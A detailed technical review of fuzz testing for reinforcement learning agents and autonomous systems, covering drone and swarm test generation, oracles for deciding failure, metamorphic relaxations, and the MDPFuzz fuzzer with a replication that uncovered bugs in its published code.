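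The training data came from 2,716 simulated flights along one straight route. To use the network on another route, the team picks a straight stretch, then shifts and rotates the map so that the stretch lines up with the original route. A random generator creates layouts of boxes, and the method keeps those with the smallest distances predicted by the network. Further rounds swap in new layouts for variety, as long as the predicted distance stays below 1.5 metres. The team runs only the final selection in the simulator.

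About 10% of the training flights (265) came within 1.5 metres of a box. When the network did the choosing, 42% did (375 of a budget of 900 flights). The two rates aren't quite comparable, because the training flights followed a straight route and the later ones flew three competition missions.

The network's predictions were poor. On flights like those in the training data, the typical error (root mean square) was 0.50 metres. It rose to 0.71 metres on a mission that crosses the obstacle area once, 1.35 metres with two crossings and 1.46 metres with three. The last figure is nearly as large as the 1.5-metre limit that the network is supposed to predict. Shrinah and colleagues attribute the extra error to the additional crossings, which were absent from the training data. The network still helped because it only had to pick out layouts that were more dangerous than average.

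The 42% figure also excludes the flights used to train the network. If the team had spent all 3,616 flights on random tests, a 10% rate would have produced about 353 dangerous ones on the competition missions, close to the 375 found with the network. On these figures, it takes roughly 830 guided flights for the network to overtake random testing. Later users should benefit much more, because the team has published both the network and the data, so they can skip the training.

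Shrinah and colleagues' selected layouts varied more than any rival's on all three missions under the 2026 scoring, but the resulting flight paths ranked third or fourth out of four for variety. They suggest that the drone swerved in much the same way each time because their boxes were small and confined to a narrow zone. They calculate that their method would have come first under the 2024 and 2025 rules and second under the 2026 rules.

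### Drone swarms

In a swarm, a fault in one drone can also make another crash. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) looks for cases in which an attacker sends one drone a false position and the disturbance spreads until drones collide.

Testing every pair of drones with every false position would waste most runs. SwarmFuzzGraph, one of the study's two fuzzers, first draws a graph of how the drones influence each other and uses it to pick pairs that are likely to collide. It then adjusts the attack step by step to bring them closer together. Using the graph raised the fuzzer's success rate more than tenfold.

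The other, SwarmFuzzBinary, is simpler. It assumes that shifting the false position further always brings two drones closer together. If the drones collide with a 16-metre shift but not without one, the fuzzer tries 8 metres, then 4 or 12 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range. Four runs locate the smallest shift that causes a collision to within a metre. The search can go wrong if a larger shift sometimes makes the swarm safer.

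SwarmFuzzGraph found a weakness under deliberate attack 48.8% of the time on average. SwarmFuzzBinary's success rate was 60.2% on one swarm control algorithm and 86.5% on another. Both succeeded more often with larger swarms and larger false shifts. These rates don't measure how often a swarm collides in normal use. The study describes its targets as popular swarm control algorithms, so the results should not count as evidence about reinforcement learning agents.

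### How researchers test drones that learned to fly

Studies of reinforcement learning drones usually test their agents in a fixed set of simulated scenes. In *End-to-End Motion Planning of Quadrotors Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an early example, the agent flew five times in each of ten AirSim environments. It never crashed in the easier environments. In the dense ones, it avoided a crash in 73% of flights and reached the goal in 67%. In some flights that didn't reach the goal, it stayed in one clear area. Even if none of the 50 flights had crashed, the true crash rate could still have been as high as 6% by the $3/n$ rule.

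Newer studies choose their scenes more carefully. *Robust Policy Learning for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance with Causal Feature Selection* (2024) tests several camera-guided drones in a snowy mountain scene and a forest, neither seen in training, and adds unfamiliar obstacles. *CMRL* (2026) trains an agent in Flightmare with obstacles of one size and tests it with six sizes. All the obstacles are upright cylinders, and the spacing grows with their width so that the drone can always get through. This isolates the effect of size well, but it can't uncover problems with walls, wind or a weak motor.

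*SIGN* (2025) comes closest to the competition set-up. Its agent learned in the Habitat simulator and then flew among poles in Gazebo, with PX4 handling the flight. It made ten flights for each pair of start and goal. Failures came mainly from a learned collision predictor that misjudged the danger, so the drone reacted late. At 3 metres a second, reacting 0.3 seconds late uses up the design's entire safety margin of 0.9 metres.

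A fuzzer could extend these tests. *SIGN*'s pole layouts would make good seeds, and the fuzzer could use the distance to the nearest pole to measure whether a mutation had brought the drone closer to a collision. The competition entries already fuzz PX4's conventional planner this way, and much of their code for placing obstacles could work unchanged if a learned agent replaced the planner.

### ACAS Xu, the aircraft case in fuzzing studies

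Pang and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Mazouni and Gotlieb all use ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, as their aircraft example. They test a version made of 45 neural networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same height (nine values).

At each step the system picks one of five advisories: clear of conflict (carry straight on), or a weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second) turn to the left or right. The fuzzer from He and colleagues slightly changes the starting positions and speeds of both aircraft, caps speed at 1,100 feet a second and discards any state outside the permitted range. It then runs the encounter and checks for a collision. Mazouni and Gotlieb describe the test case as four numbers.

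At 1,100 feet per second, a strong turn follows a circle about four miles in radius, so an aircraft can't dodge at the last moment. The starting positions therefore strongly affect whether it can avoid a collision, and the tester has to separate collisions caused by bad advice from those that no advice could have prevented.

These networks learned from labelled examples, not by reinforcement learning. Unlike Roach's testers, the tester here can look up what the network should have advised in any state covered by the lookup table it copies. If the table would also have led to the collision, the network copied it faithfully and the fault lies elsewhere. However, to use a reward-guided fuzzer, the tester has to write a reward, because training by example doesn't supply one.

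### What carries over from CARLA

Kang and colleagues give drone control as one reason for their 2026 comparison of fuzzers, but the comparison contains no drone benchmark. The drone searches described above test conventional avoidance code or swarm algorithms rather than reinforcement learning agents.

The closest these fuzzing studies come to testing a flying reinforcement learning agent is Lunar Lander, a simple simulated task in which the agent lands a spacecraft. Mazouni and Gotlieb varied only the horizontal and vertical components of the initial push on the craft. They also tried four million evenly spaced pushes and found that about 0.5% led to failure, with the failures clustered in certain regions of the range tested. Both of their fuzzers only matched random testing, even though clustered failures should favour a guided search. This is a reason not to assume that guidance will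 help with drones, but the task has no wind, no obstacles and a fixed landscape, so it can't settle the question.

Findings from CARLA that depend on the simulator being slow should also hold for PX4 in Gazebo. A PX4 flight takes even longer than a CARLA episode, so a fuzzer can compute for several seconds before each flight and still run nearly as many tests. gym-pybullet-drones is closer to the two-legged walker, where a slow fuzzer runs fewer than half as many tests as a fast one in the same time.

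Kang and colleagues also found that different fuzzers rarely exposed failures from the same seeds. This pattern held outside CARLA too and has no obvious connection with roads, so it makes sense for drone testers to run more than one fuzzer.

The ranking of the fuzzers is much less likely to transfer to drones. It changed across Kang and colleagues' three tasks, and in CARLA some methods' results varied by more than half from run to run. Roach's failure rate also can't be used to estimate a drone's.

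The driving agent Roach can ignore the weather because it drives from a map, but wind pushes a drone whatever its agent can see. Weather mutations that were probably wasted on Roach could therefore be among the most productive for a drone.

Checking whether a drone test case is fair would require a second controller in place of CaRL. A tester could try PX4's avoidance module, but it failed often enough in the competitions to be unreliable for this check, which would discard any solvable test that both controllers fail.

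## Deciding what counts as a failure

A fuzzer can run thousands of episodes overnight, far more than anyone could watch, so it needs an automatic rule for which ones to report. Testers call this rule the oracle. In many papers, "crash" means any episode the oracle flags, even when nothing collides.

### Why a changed action is a poor sign of a fault

A driving agent can recover from a single inconsistent decision, so flagging every such decision, as testers do with image classifiers, can report errors that don't stop the car from driving normally. Pang and colleagues tested this in CARLA. Two seconds into a drive, when the agent was steering almost straight ahead, they forced the steering halfway to full right. The agent brought it back to nearly zero over the next few frames, and the car was soon driving normally again.

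In the larger experiment described earlier, they forced the steering hard left or hard right in random frames of 1,000 runs, each 100 decisions long. The full results were:

| Share of decisions forced | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in a collision | 0% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 6.0% | 11.5% |

Forcing 1% of decisions means forcing one frame per run. If 1,000 runs produce no collisions, then by the $3/n$ rule, a single forced frame causes a collision in at most 0.3% of such drives.

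The experiment provides weaker evidence about mistakes that persist. Each forced frame lasted a tenth of a second, and random jerks to the left and right partly cancel out. An agent that misreads a bend may steer the wrong way for many frames in a row, which is probably much more dangerous than the same number of scattered errors.

When Pang and colleagues altered only the starting state, their fuzzer found about 162 collisions in roughly 3,500 episodes, or 4.7%. They got a higher rate by forcing a quarter of the steering, but the fuzzer's collisions are more useful to an engineer because the agent itself made every decision that led to them.

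### Four kinds of oracle

| Oracle | Example of a failure | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical event | The car hits another vehicle | Another driver runs into the agent's car at a red light |
| Missed goal | The car hasn't arrived after 200 steps | The agent waits properly behind a broken-down lorry |
| Low total reward | The episode scores below a set threshold | The agent gives up some progress to stay safe |
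| Comparison | The agent copes with heavy traffic but collides once the tester removes a car | Removing the car lets the traffic behind it speed up |

Pang and colleagues define every failure as a physical event, which is a collision for cars and aircraft and a fall for the two-legged robot in BipedalWalker. These events are easy to detect and hard to dispute. However, a car that never moved would pass a test that checked only for collisions.

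In CARLA, Kang and colleagues count a failure if the car collides or doesn't reach its destination within 200 steps. Their CARLA "crashes" therefore include cars that got stuck or drove too slowly, and they report a single total for collisions and timeouts. In MountainCar, the task with the underpowered car on a hill, there is nothing to hit, so every "crash" is a car that didn't get up the hill in time.

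A time limit can be stricter than it looks. In the street example, the car has to cover 200 metres at about 10 metres a second, and it makes ten decisions, or steps, a second. It needs about 200 steps on a clear road, so with a 200-step limit, a car that stopped at one red light would fail.

Total reward is a convenient oracle because the simulator already calculates it, but a safe episode can score lower than a collision. Kang et al. describe an earlier fuzzer, AgentFuzz, that labels an episode as failed if its reward falls below a preset threshold. Suppose, as before, that the car earns a point per metre and loses 100 points for a collision. A car that collides after 190 metres scores 90, while one that stops safely behind a broken-down lorry after 80 metres scores 80. Any threshold that catches the collision also flags the safe stop. He et al. explicitly don't count an episode as a failure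 if its reward is low but nothing catastrophic happened. Reward is more useful for deciding where to search next.

### Comparing a task with an easier version

When nobody can say what the right output is, software testers can use metamorphic testing, which checks whether two outputs relate as they should. For example, closing a road should never make the shortest route between two towns shorter, so a route planner that gives a shorter route after the closure has a bug, even if the tester doesn't know the right route. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing reinforcement learning policies, includes metamorphic testing for such cases.

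*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to whole episodes. Its fuzzer, π-fuzz, compares a situation with a "relaxation" of it, a version that is at least as easy. In a two-lane highway task, for example, removing another car gives a relaxation, because any decisions that got a driver through before would still work. If the agent succeeds with the extra car there but crashes without it, the tester can tell that the crash was avoidable, even without knowing the best way to drive.

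When the traffic is random, the argument needs probabilities. Write $P(\pi,s)$ for the probability that agent $\pi$ fails from state $s$, and $P^*(s)$ for the lowest failure probability that any agent could achieve there. The agent has a bug at a state if it fails there more often than the best possible agent would. If $t$ is a relaxation of $s$ and the agent fails more often from $t$, then

$$P^*(t) \le P^*(s) \le P(\pi,s) < P(\pi,t).$$

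Suppose a tester sees an agent do worse in situation $t$ than in situation $s$, even though $t$ is at least as easy. The best possible agent would do at least as well in $t$ as in $s$, and in $s$ it would do at least as well as the tested agent. The tested agent therefore does worse in $t$ than it could.

The team wrote the relaxations by hand, which took little expertise. In Lunar Lander they lowered the ground to give the craft more time, and for the two-legged robot they smoothed the terrain. They kept the changes small because an agent that copes with a hard situation is unlikely to fail in a much easier one.

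π-fuzz has two main ways of making the comparison. The thorough one estimates each failure probability from 50 runs. The cheap one runs each version once with the same random-number seed. The highway task is simple enough for the team to calculate exactly which failures were avoidable, so they could check both. On average, the thorough method flagged 553 states against an exact total of 589, and the cheap one flagged 71 failing runs against about 80. They also tried a rule that reports a bug when the agent succeeds in the harder version but chooses a different first action in the easier one. The rule doesn't check whether the agent then fails, so it can raise false alarms. Even with those left out, it identified only about 40 of the 80, which is further evidence that a changed action is a poor guide.

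Both methods can raise false alarms. Suppose that even the best agent fails 10% of the time in some situation, and that the agent being tested also fails 10% of the time there and 12% of the time in each harder version. This agent has no bug. With 50 runs each, the expected number of failures is five in the easier situation and six in a harder one, but about 27% of the harder versions would show four or fewer by chance. π-fuzz tries up to 500 harder versions and reports a bug as soon as the agent fails less often in one of them than in the easier situation, so a false alarm is almost certain. Eniser and colleagues say that 50 runs seemed reasonable in limited experiments and leave proper confidence bounds to future work.

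The faster method may count a sound decision as a failure because it happened to turn out badly. For example, a car may sensibly stay in its lane because the driver alongside almost never cuts in. If that driver does cut in under one random-number seed, the method may fault the car's agent because another agent that had changed lanes for no good reason would have escaped. This seems to have been rare in practice. In Lunar Lander, the 50-run comparison confirmed 98% of the failures that the faster method flagged.

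Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, compare rewards instead, and use the states they find as starting points for further training. They flag the easier of two states only if the agent earns less reward from it than from the harder one in all $N$ paired runs. If the agent did equally well in both, and ties never occurred, this would happen by chance with probability $1/2^N$. Testing 1,000 such pairs would produce about 31 false alarms with five runs per pair, but only about one with ten.

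Comparing the two versions also misses faults that make the agent fail in both, which is why *Gimitest* describes these relations as necessary for correct behaviour but not sufficient. Relaxations are harder to find in CARLA than on the toy highway, where the other cars hold a constant speed and never change lanes. In CARLA the other vehicles react to each other, so removing one can put another in the agent's way.

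### Could a better agent have succeeded?

A failure shows a fault in the agent only if a better agent could have succeeded. If a lorry blocks the only lane, for example, any agent will be late. Pang and colleagues' definition requires a starting state from which an ideal agent would never crash. It is rarely possible to check this exactly. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* explains that deciding whether a state exposes a bug is as hard as finding the best plan from that state.

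Skipping the check for whether a failure was avoidable can badly mislead the tester. When Eniser and colleagues searched for a way out of the Lunar Lander states in which their agent had failed, they found that at least half of the failures were unavoidable. The share was probably high because π-fuzz creates test states by taking up to 25 random steps from an earlier state, after which the craft may already be bound to fail. A fuzzer that alters only the start of an episode should produce fewer unavoidable failures, but it can still produce some.

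The easiest safeguard against impossible tasks is to limit the range of the mutations. In BipedalWalker, Pang and colleagues keep the first 20 frames of ground flat and put a flat stretch between any two obstacles. In MountainCar, Kang and colleagues change the car's starting position but not its speed. Setting these limits requires knowing in advance which values make a task impossible.

CARLA's own checks also help by preventing a car from being placed inside a wall or another vehicle, but they don't guarantee that the car can reach its destination. Pang and colleagues argue that all their CARLA cases are solvable because the agent's car starts at rest and the set-up guarantees that other vehicles won't cause a crash, so the agent could simply stay where it is. That argument works when only collisions count as failures. Under Kang and colleagues' oracle, a car that stays where it is fails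 for not arriving, so a starting state that is a fair test under a collision-only oracle can be impossible under this one.

### Checking with a second agent

Kang and colleagues use a more direct check. When the agent under test fails, they give the same case to a second agent that someone trained independently. They keep the failure only if the second agent completes the task. For each task they chose the agent with the lowest failure rate in random tests:

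| Task | Second agent | Its failure rate in random cases |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | An agent trained with PPO | 0% |
| BipedalWalker | An agent trained with SAC, another reinforcement learning algorithm | 0% |
| CARLA | CaRL | 2.5% |

If a second agent succeeds at a case the tested agent failed, and the simulator has no randomness, this proves that the task was possible. If the second agent also fails, the case may be impossible or merely too hard for both agents. The check discards every case that both agents fail, so it misses any weakness they share.

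In CARLA, the number of failures the check discards depends on how often Roach and CaRL fail in the same cases. In 1,000 random cases, Roach fails about 72 times and CaRL about 25. If their failures were unrelated, the check would discard about two of Roach's 72. If CaRL failed only in cases where Roach also failed, the check would discard 25, or more than a third. In Kang and colleagues' 12-hour random tests, 6.6% of cases were valid failures, close to Roach's failure rate of 7.2%. This suggests that the check discarded few failures, although the 7.2% estimate comes from 1,000 episodes and could easily be off by a percentage point.

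The overlap may well be larger for fuzzed cases, since a fuzzer seeks out difficult situations. Roach and CaRL also both learned by PPO and drive from a top-down map, so a fast vehicle approaching from beyond the edge of their maps could make both fail. A camera-based agent as referee might share fewer of Roach's weaknesses, but it would make vision errors of its own. A tester could instead save the discarded cases separately and check a sample by hand.

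Luck can also make the check keep cases it should discard. Suppose that in some case a neighbouring driver swerves at random, and that any agent would be hit with probability $q$. The check counts this as a fault if the first agent is hit and the second is not, which happens with probability

$$q(1-q).$$

This peaks at one in four when $q$ is one half. Neither agent did anything wrong. CARLA's newer settings can remove much of the randomness, but the traffic reacts to the two agents' different driving, so they may still face different hazards.

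Repeating each case would help to distinguish luck from skill. If the first agent fails all ten repeats and the second succeeds in all ten, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. At 18 seconds an episode, ten more runs for each agent take about six minutes per case. Random testing found an average of 157 valid failures in 12 hours, so repeating them all would take nearly 16 hours, longer than the original search.

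How much the second agent's success means also depends on the oracle. Kang and colleagues' rule for CARLA covers collisions and arrival but not traffic lights. If Roach waits at a red light and runs out of time, while CaRL drives through the light and arrives, the check would record a fault in Roach. This may be uncommon, because CaRL's training penalises breaking traffic rules.

### Counting failures

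After the validity check, Kang and colleagues count "unique crashes". They treat two failures as distinct if they differ in their starting state or their trajectory, the path the episode takes. They reason that a car may hit the same obstacle from two slightly different positions because of different flaws, misjudging the gap in one case and reacting too slowly in the other.

That can happen, but the definition also counts near-identical crashes from one flaw as separate. Suppose an agent brakes too late whenever the neighbouring car starts between 11.0 and 11.5 metres ahead. Starts at 11.40, 11.41 and 11.42 metres lead to three slightly different collisions, which count as three unique crashes. A fuzzer that keeps mutating a seed close to this range can raise its total indefinitely without finding a second fault. Read literally, the definition would even count a crash as new when only the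 fog had changed, including for Roach, whose input doesn't include fog and whose car would follow exactly the same path.

A fuzzer that reports 300 unique crashes could have found 300 faults or only three. Kang et al.'s clustering of the failures suggests that the fuzzer with the highest count in CARLA mostly found very similar ones. He et al. object to duplicates because each one uses simulator time that could have gone towards finding something new.

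Eniser and colleagues limit near-copies by requiring a minimum distance between test states. A new state joins the pool only if it is far enough from every state already there. They compared results with and without this filter:

| Task | Failures found without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 96.2 | 71.2 |
| Lunar Lander | 336.2 | 59.1 |
| BipedalWalker | 12.8 | 13.3 |

The paper attributes the drop in Lunar Lander to the extra time needed to fill the pool. Some of the drop probably also comes from removing duplicates, because the two closest failures found without the filter were almost identical.

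The filter replaces one arbitrary choice with another, the distance threshold. Eniser and colleagues set the highway threshold by looking at how different the states appeared, and a higher or lower one would have changed the number of distinct failures. The distance between two states also combines every number in them, so if a state includes both positions and speeds, switching the speeds from metres per second to kilometres per hour could change which failures count as distinct.

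## Mutating starting conditions with reward and coverage as guides

Once testers have an oracle, they must choose which starting states to run. MDPFuzz, published by Pang and colleagues in 2022, uses two guides. One is the agent's total reward, since a low reward often means something is going wrong. The other is coverage, so MDPFuzz also keeps a test case if it leads the agent through an unfamiliar sequence of states. Later fuzzers borrowed much of this design, but a 2024 replication found that MDPFuzz usually did as well or better with coverage guidance switched off.

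### The loop, step by step

1. Draw random starting states for two hours. These are the first seeds.
2. Estimate each seed's sensitivity by running it, changing it slightly and running it again.
3. Pick a seed at random, giving sensitive seeds a higher chance.
4. Mutate the seed by adding small random changes.
5. Check that the result is a valid test case.
6. Run the agent from it for a fixed number of steps, such as 100 in CARLA.
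7. Apply the oracle. If the episode failed, save the test case in the list of failures and go back to step 3.
8. If the episode didn't fail, add the test case to the seeds if its total reward is lower than that of the seed it came from, or if its sequence of states is new. Otherwise discard it.

MDPFuzz repeats steps 3 to 8 for 12 hours. It must compute the sensitivity of each test case it adds to the seeds, which takes at least one more episode.

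The mutations depend on the task. In CARLA, MDPFuzz changes the angle and position of all 100 vehicles, including the agent's. It draws each shift in position from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the shifts are smaller than one unit. In BipedalWalker, it changes the order in which the robot meets flat ground, steps, pits and stumps.

MDPFuzz doesn't add failing test cases to its seed pool, so it spends no time mutating failures it has already found. It can still collect near-duplicate failures, because the seed that produced a failure stays in the pool and may produce a similar one later.

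### Why only the starting state changes

Pang and colleagues also tried altering the scene mid-drive. They found that this could change the agent's decision, but the altered frame no longer fitted the frames around it. If a car vanishes from one lane and appears in another, and the agent then collides, an engineer can't tell whether the agent would ever fail on a real road. When the fuzzer changes only the starting conditions, everything that follows comes from the simulator's physics, the other vehicles and the agent's decisions.

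Because the fuzzer changes only the starting conditions, it has only indirect control over later events, such as another car cutting in. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may therefore miss some failures, and suggest that later work look for efficient ways to generate realistic changes along the whole path. They also considered larger changes to roads and buildings, but these would need hand-written templates for each task, which would make the fuzzer less general.

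### Sensitivity decides which seed to try

The sensitivity of a starting state $s$ is the change in total reward divided by the size of the change that caused it:

$$E(s) = \frac{|r - r'|}{\lVert \Delta s \rVert_2}$$

Here $r$ is the total reward from $s$, $r'$ is the total reward after a small random change $\Delta s$, and the denominator is the Euclidean length of that change. MDPFuzz then picks each seed with probability proportional to its sensitivity.

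In the street example, a pool of three seeds might look like this (the values are made up):

| Seed | Reward | Reward after the change | Size of change | Sensitivity | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 200 | 196 | 0.5 | 8 | 8% |
| Car 12 metres ahead in the next lane | 190 | 150 | 0.5 | 80 | 80% |
| Van parked near the junction | 195 | 189 | 0.5 | 12 | 12% |

The sensitivities add up to 100, so each one is also a percentage. MDPFuzz will spend most of its time on the car in the next lane, where a change of half a unit lowered the agent's reward by 40 points. Such a steep drop suggests a failure may be nearby.

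The estimate is rough because it rests on a single random change. The same seed may score 80 if that change brings the neighbouring car closer, but almost nothing if it moves the car further away. MDPFuzz will rarely pick the seed after a low score, because it measures each seed only once. The formula also ignores the direction of the change in reward, so a seed can look promising because the agent did much better after the change.

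Oddly, MDPFuzz's published pseudocode doesn't apply the oracle to the slightly changed episode. If the agent collides in that episode, the collision raises the seed's sensitivity but isn't added to the list of failures.

### One mutation through the keep-or-discard rule

Suppose MDPFuzz picks the second seed, which has a reward of 190, and moves the neighbouring car from 12 metres ahead to 11.4. The agent brakes late and swerves slightly but reaches the junction with a reward of 192. The oracle finds no failure, and the reward hasn't fallen.

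MDPFuzz next checks how familiar the sequence of states is by calculating its density, which is low if earlier episodes rarely followed a similar path. In an example from Pang and colleagues, a new sequence has a density of 0.008, below the threshold of 0.01, so MDPFuzz adds the test case to the seeds. It then updates its record of familiar paths, which raises the density of that sequence to 0.048. If another mutation produces nearly the same late braking and swerve, MDPFuzz will discard it unless its reward is lower than its parent's.

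Suppose MDPFuzz moves the car again, to 11.2 metres, and the reward falls from 192 to 170. MDPFuzz adds this test case to the seeds because its reward is lower, whether or not its path is new. A further mutation, to 11.0 metres, might cause a collision. Repeated small mutations can therefore lead to a failure step by step.

The descent works only if the reward falls gradually as the danger rises, which doesn't happen in every task. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of Cart Pole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Every successful episode earns the same reward, whether the pole stayed upright or nearly fell. The reward therefore can't fall until the agent fails, and a seed's sensitivity is zero unless the small change causes a failure.

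### How MDPFuzz measures an unfamiliar path

The obvious way to judge whether a path is new is to compare it with every earlier path. Pang and colleagues timed this for their CARLA agent, using sequences of 100 states with 17 numbers in each:

| Earlier sequences | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing with each one | 5.3 s | 26.1 s | 54.2 s | 156.9 s |
| Calculating a density | 0.25 s | 0.25 s | 0.25 s | 0.25 s |

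At 157 seconds each, there would be time for only 275 comparisons in 12 hours, even if the episodes themselves took no time.

The faster method summarises all the earlier paths in a probability density, a function that is high where states are common and low where they are rare. Estimating one directly for whole sequences would be impractical. A sequence of 100 states contains 1,700 numbers, and even a single bell-shaped distribution in that many dimensions needs about 1.4 million values to describe how the numbers vary together.

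The Markov property makes the problem much smaller. If the next state depends only on the present one, the density of a whole path is the density of its first state multiplied by the density of each step given the state before it. The density of a step is in turn the density of the two states occurring together, divided by the density of the earlier one. For a path of $M$ states, this gives

$$p(s_0, \dots, s_{M-1}) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{M-2}\frac{p(s_t, s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}.$$

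MDPFuzz therefore needs only two densities, one for single states (17 numbers in CARLA) and one for pairs of consecutive states (34 numbers). It estimates each with a Gaussian mixture model, which adds together several bell-shaped clouds:

$$p(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} \phi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k).$$

Each cloud $k$ has a weight $\phi_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ and a spread $\Sigma_k$. Pang and colleagues use ten clouds in each model. Describing a cloud's spread takes 153 values for single states and 595 for pairs, so the calculation is now manageable.

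The models also have to change as new paths arrive. The usual fitting method goes back over all the data each time, which would get slower throughout the run. MDPFuzz instead keeps three running averages for each cloud and adjusts them after each new state $x$:

$$\begin{aligned} a_k &\leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,a_k + \gamma\, w_k \\ b_k &\leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,b_k + \gamma\, w_k x \\ c_k &\leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,c_k + \gamma\, w_k x x^{\top} \end{aligned}$$

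$w_k$ is the density of cloud $k$ at the new state, so clouds near that state change the most. MDPFuzz can calculate each cloud's weight, centre and spread from the averages alone. It can therefore discard the state after the update, and an update takes the same time after 3,000 sequences as after 100.

With $\gamma = 0.01$, each update multiplies the old averages by 0.99. One path of 100 states shrinks them to about 37% of their former size, and five shrink them to under 1%. The models can therefore lose part of their record of older paths and treat those paths as new again.

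The measure represents the state with seventeen numbers, too few to describe 100 vehicles, so the fuzzer may treat two drives as similar even though the traffic around the car was quite different. The Markov property also fails for such an incomplete state, so the formula is only approximate.

Multiplying so many ratios also tends to make the result very small or very large. A path of 100 states has 99 ratios, whose product is about 0.00003 if each is 0.9 and about 12,500 if each is 1.1. Mazouni and Gotlieb observed that most of the densities were close to zero or infinity. The threshold of 0.01 therefore mostly separates paths whose typical ratio is below 1 from those where it is above 1. Which side a path falls on depends partly on the units. Recording one coordinate in centimetres instead of metres divides every ratio by 100, which would make nearly every path look new.

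### The original results

Pang and colleagues tested five models for 12 hours each and repeated every test three times. The averages were:

| Model under test | Task | Test cases | Failures | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Driving in CARLA | 3,477 | 161.7 | 4.7% |
| Network trained on labelled examples | ACAS Xu aircraft encounters | 161,543 | 135.7 | 0.08% |
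| Network trained by imitation | Driving in CARLA | 3,167 | 88.0 | 2.8% |
| Three cooperating reinforcement learning agents | Coop Navi | 531,200 | 80.7 | 0.02% |
| Reinforcement learning | BipedalWalker | 6,602 | 124.0 | 1.9% |

In Coop Navi, three agents have to reach landmarks without hitting each other. Pang and colleagues reported the often-quoted total of 598 failures in an earlier version of the paper, based on a single run per model. That total includes 164 collisions by the reinforcement learning agent in CARLA.

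In one of these collisions, the car started at rest, touching nothing, then accelerated for five seconds without adjusting its steering and hit a fence. Such starts were rare in the initial random sampling, where the same agent failed only once in two hours. Mutation seems to have helped a lot in CARLA, but the study did not include a full run of random testing for comparison.

Pang and colleagues tested whether coverage guidance helped by also running a version that kept test cases only if their reward fell. This version found fewer failures on every model. On ACAS Xu, the two versions found similar numbers of failures for the first four hours. The version without coverage then found almost nothing new and stopped early, while the full version found 37 more failures in the remaining eight hours.

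Pang and colleagues explain the even start by saying that many ACAS Xu failures come from obviously dangerous encounters, in which the two aircraft will collide unless one turns. Reward alone is enough to find these. Their explanation for the early stop, that the version without coverage ran out of seeds, is harder to follow because the published algorithm never removes a seed from the pool.

Plots of the visited states showed that the full version also covered a larger area. This is weak evidence for the method, and less important than the comparison of failure counts, because a fuzzer that keeps test cases for visiting unfamiliar states should visit more of them.

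### What the replication found in the code

Mazouni and Gotlieb set out to repeat these experiments because other researchers were building on MDPFuzz and using it as a baseline. They found that the published code differed from the method described in the paper, and emailed the original team about the differences.

Two of the differences affected the density calculation. The code capped every ratio in the formula at 1, as though the densities were probabilities. The cap can only lower a path's density or leave it unchanged, so at least as many paths count as new at the same threshold. Mazouni and Gotlieb took this to be a deliberate simplification.

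The code also updated the mixture models with only part of each path, using the first state for one model and a tenth of the states for the other. The original team described this as a reasonable trade-off between speed and accuracy. They added that the models weren't powerful enough to estimate long sequences, which could lead to overestimates. This concession matters because the published method relies on the models' estimates for whole sequences.

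Other differences were bugs, and the worst were in Coop Navi. The code stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy, so the stored state changed as the agents moved and ended up as the final state of the episode. Mutating it gave a very short episode that began where an earlier one had ended. The code also calculated a slightly changed state for the sensitivity estimate but never ran an episode from it. Fixing only the first bug would have made the two episodes being compared identical and every sensitivity zero.

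In the BipedalWalker code, the lines that ensure a mutation changes the seed were disabled, so about 20% of mutations left it unchanged and the fuzzer repeated the same test.

The settings differed too. The original team said its experiments used ten clouds, with $\gamma$ and the density threshold both at 0.01, but the code for ACAS Xu used five clouds and set both other values to 0.1. The team said it had changed the code later for testing and debugging. It also confirmed that it had sampled seeds for two hours, but didn't explain why the code took a number of seeds instead of a time limit.

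The version without coverage, which is essential to the original argument, was missing for every task except BipedalWalker. The BipedalWalker code still calculated the density and then ignored it, so it didn't gain the time for extra episodes that skipping the calculation should have allowed. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original comparison did the same for all the tasks, because the original team advised them to create the missing versions by changing the condition for keeping a seed.

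### Running the repaired code

Mazouni and Gotlieb then did two studies. In the reproduction, they repaired the original code, restored the confirmed settings and added a version that skipped the density calculation. They ran both versions three times on four tasks: driving in CARLA, ACAS Xu, Coop Navi and BipedalWalker.

The version without coverage found more failures in three of the four tasks, and it was ahead from the start in all three. In the fourth, CARLA, the version with coverage found more, as in the original paper.

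The clearest evidence about the 2022 experiments came from Coop Navi, where coverage guidance won with the bugs left in, as it had in the original paper, but lost once both were fixed. Mazouni and Gotlieb conclude that the bugs were already present in the original experiments. If so, the 80.7 failures reported for Coop Navi are unreliable, since many of the test cases may have started from the end of an earlier episode. Fixing the bugs also cut the number of test cases by more than half, because the episodes were no longer artificially short.

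In BipedalWalker, by contrast, repairing the mutations made no difference to the result. Skipping the density calculation probably mattered more there. In almost every task except CARLA, the version without coverage took less than six hours to run as many test cases as the full version ran in 12. In CARLA, it took 16 hours to run as many as the full version ran in 24.

### Writing the fuzzer again from scratch

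The repaired code still had the capped ratios and the partial updates, so the result might have reflected the code rather than the published method. For the second study, Mazouni and Gotlieb wrote a new implementation that followed the paper's pseudocode exactly. They also added random testing and three tasks: Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi (in which the agent picks up a passenger on a grid and drops them off).

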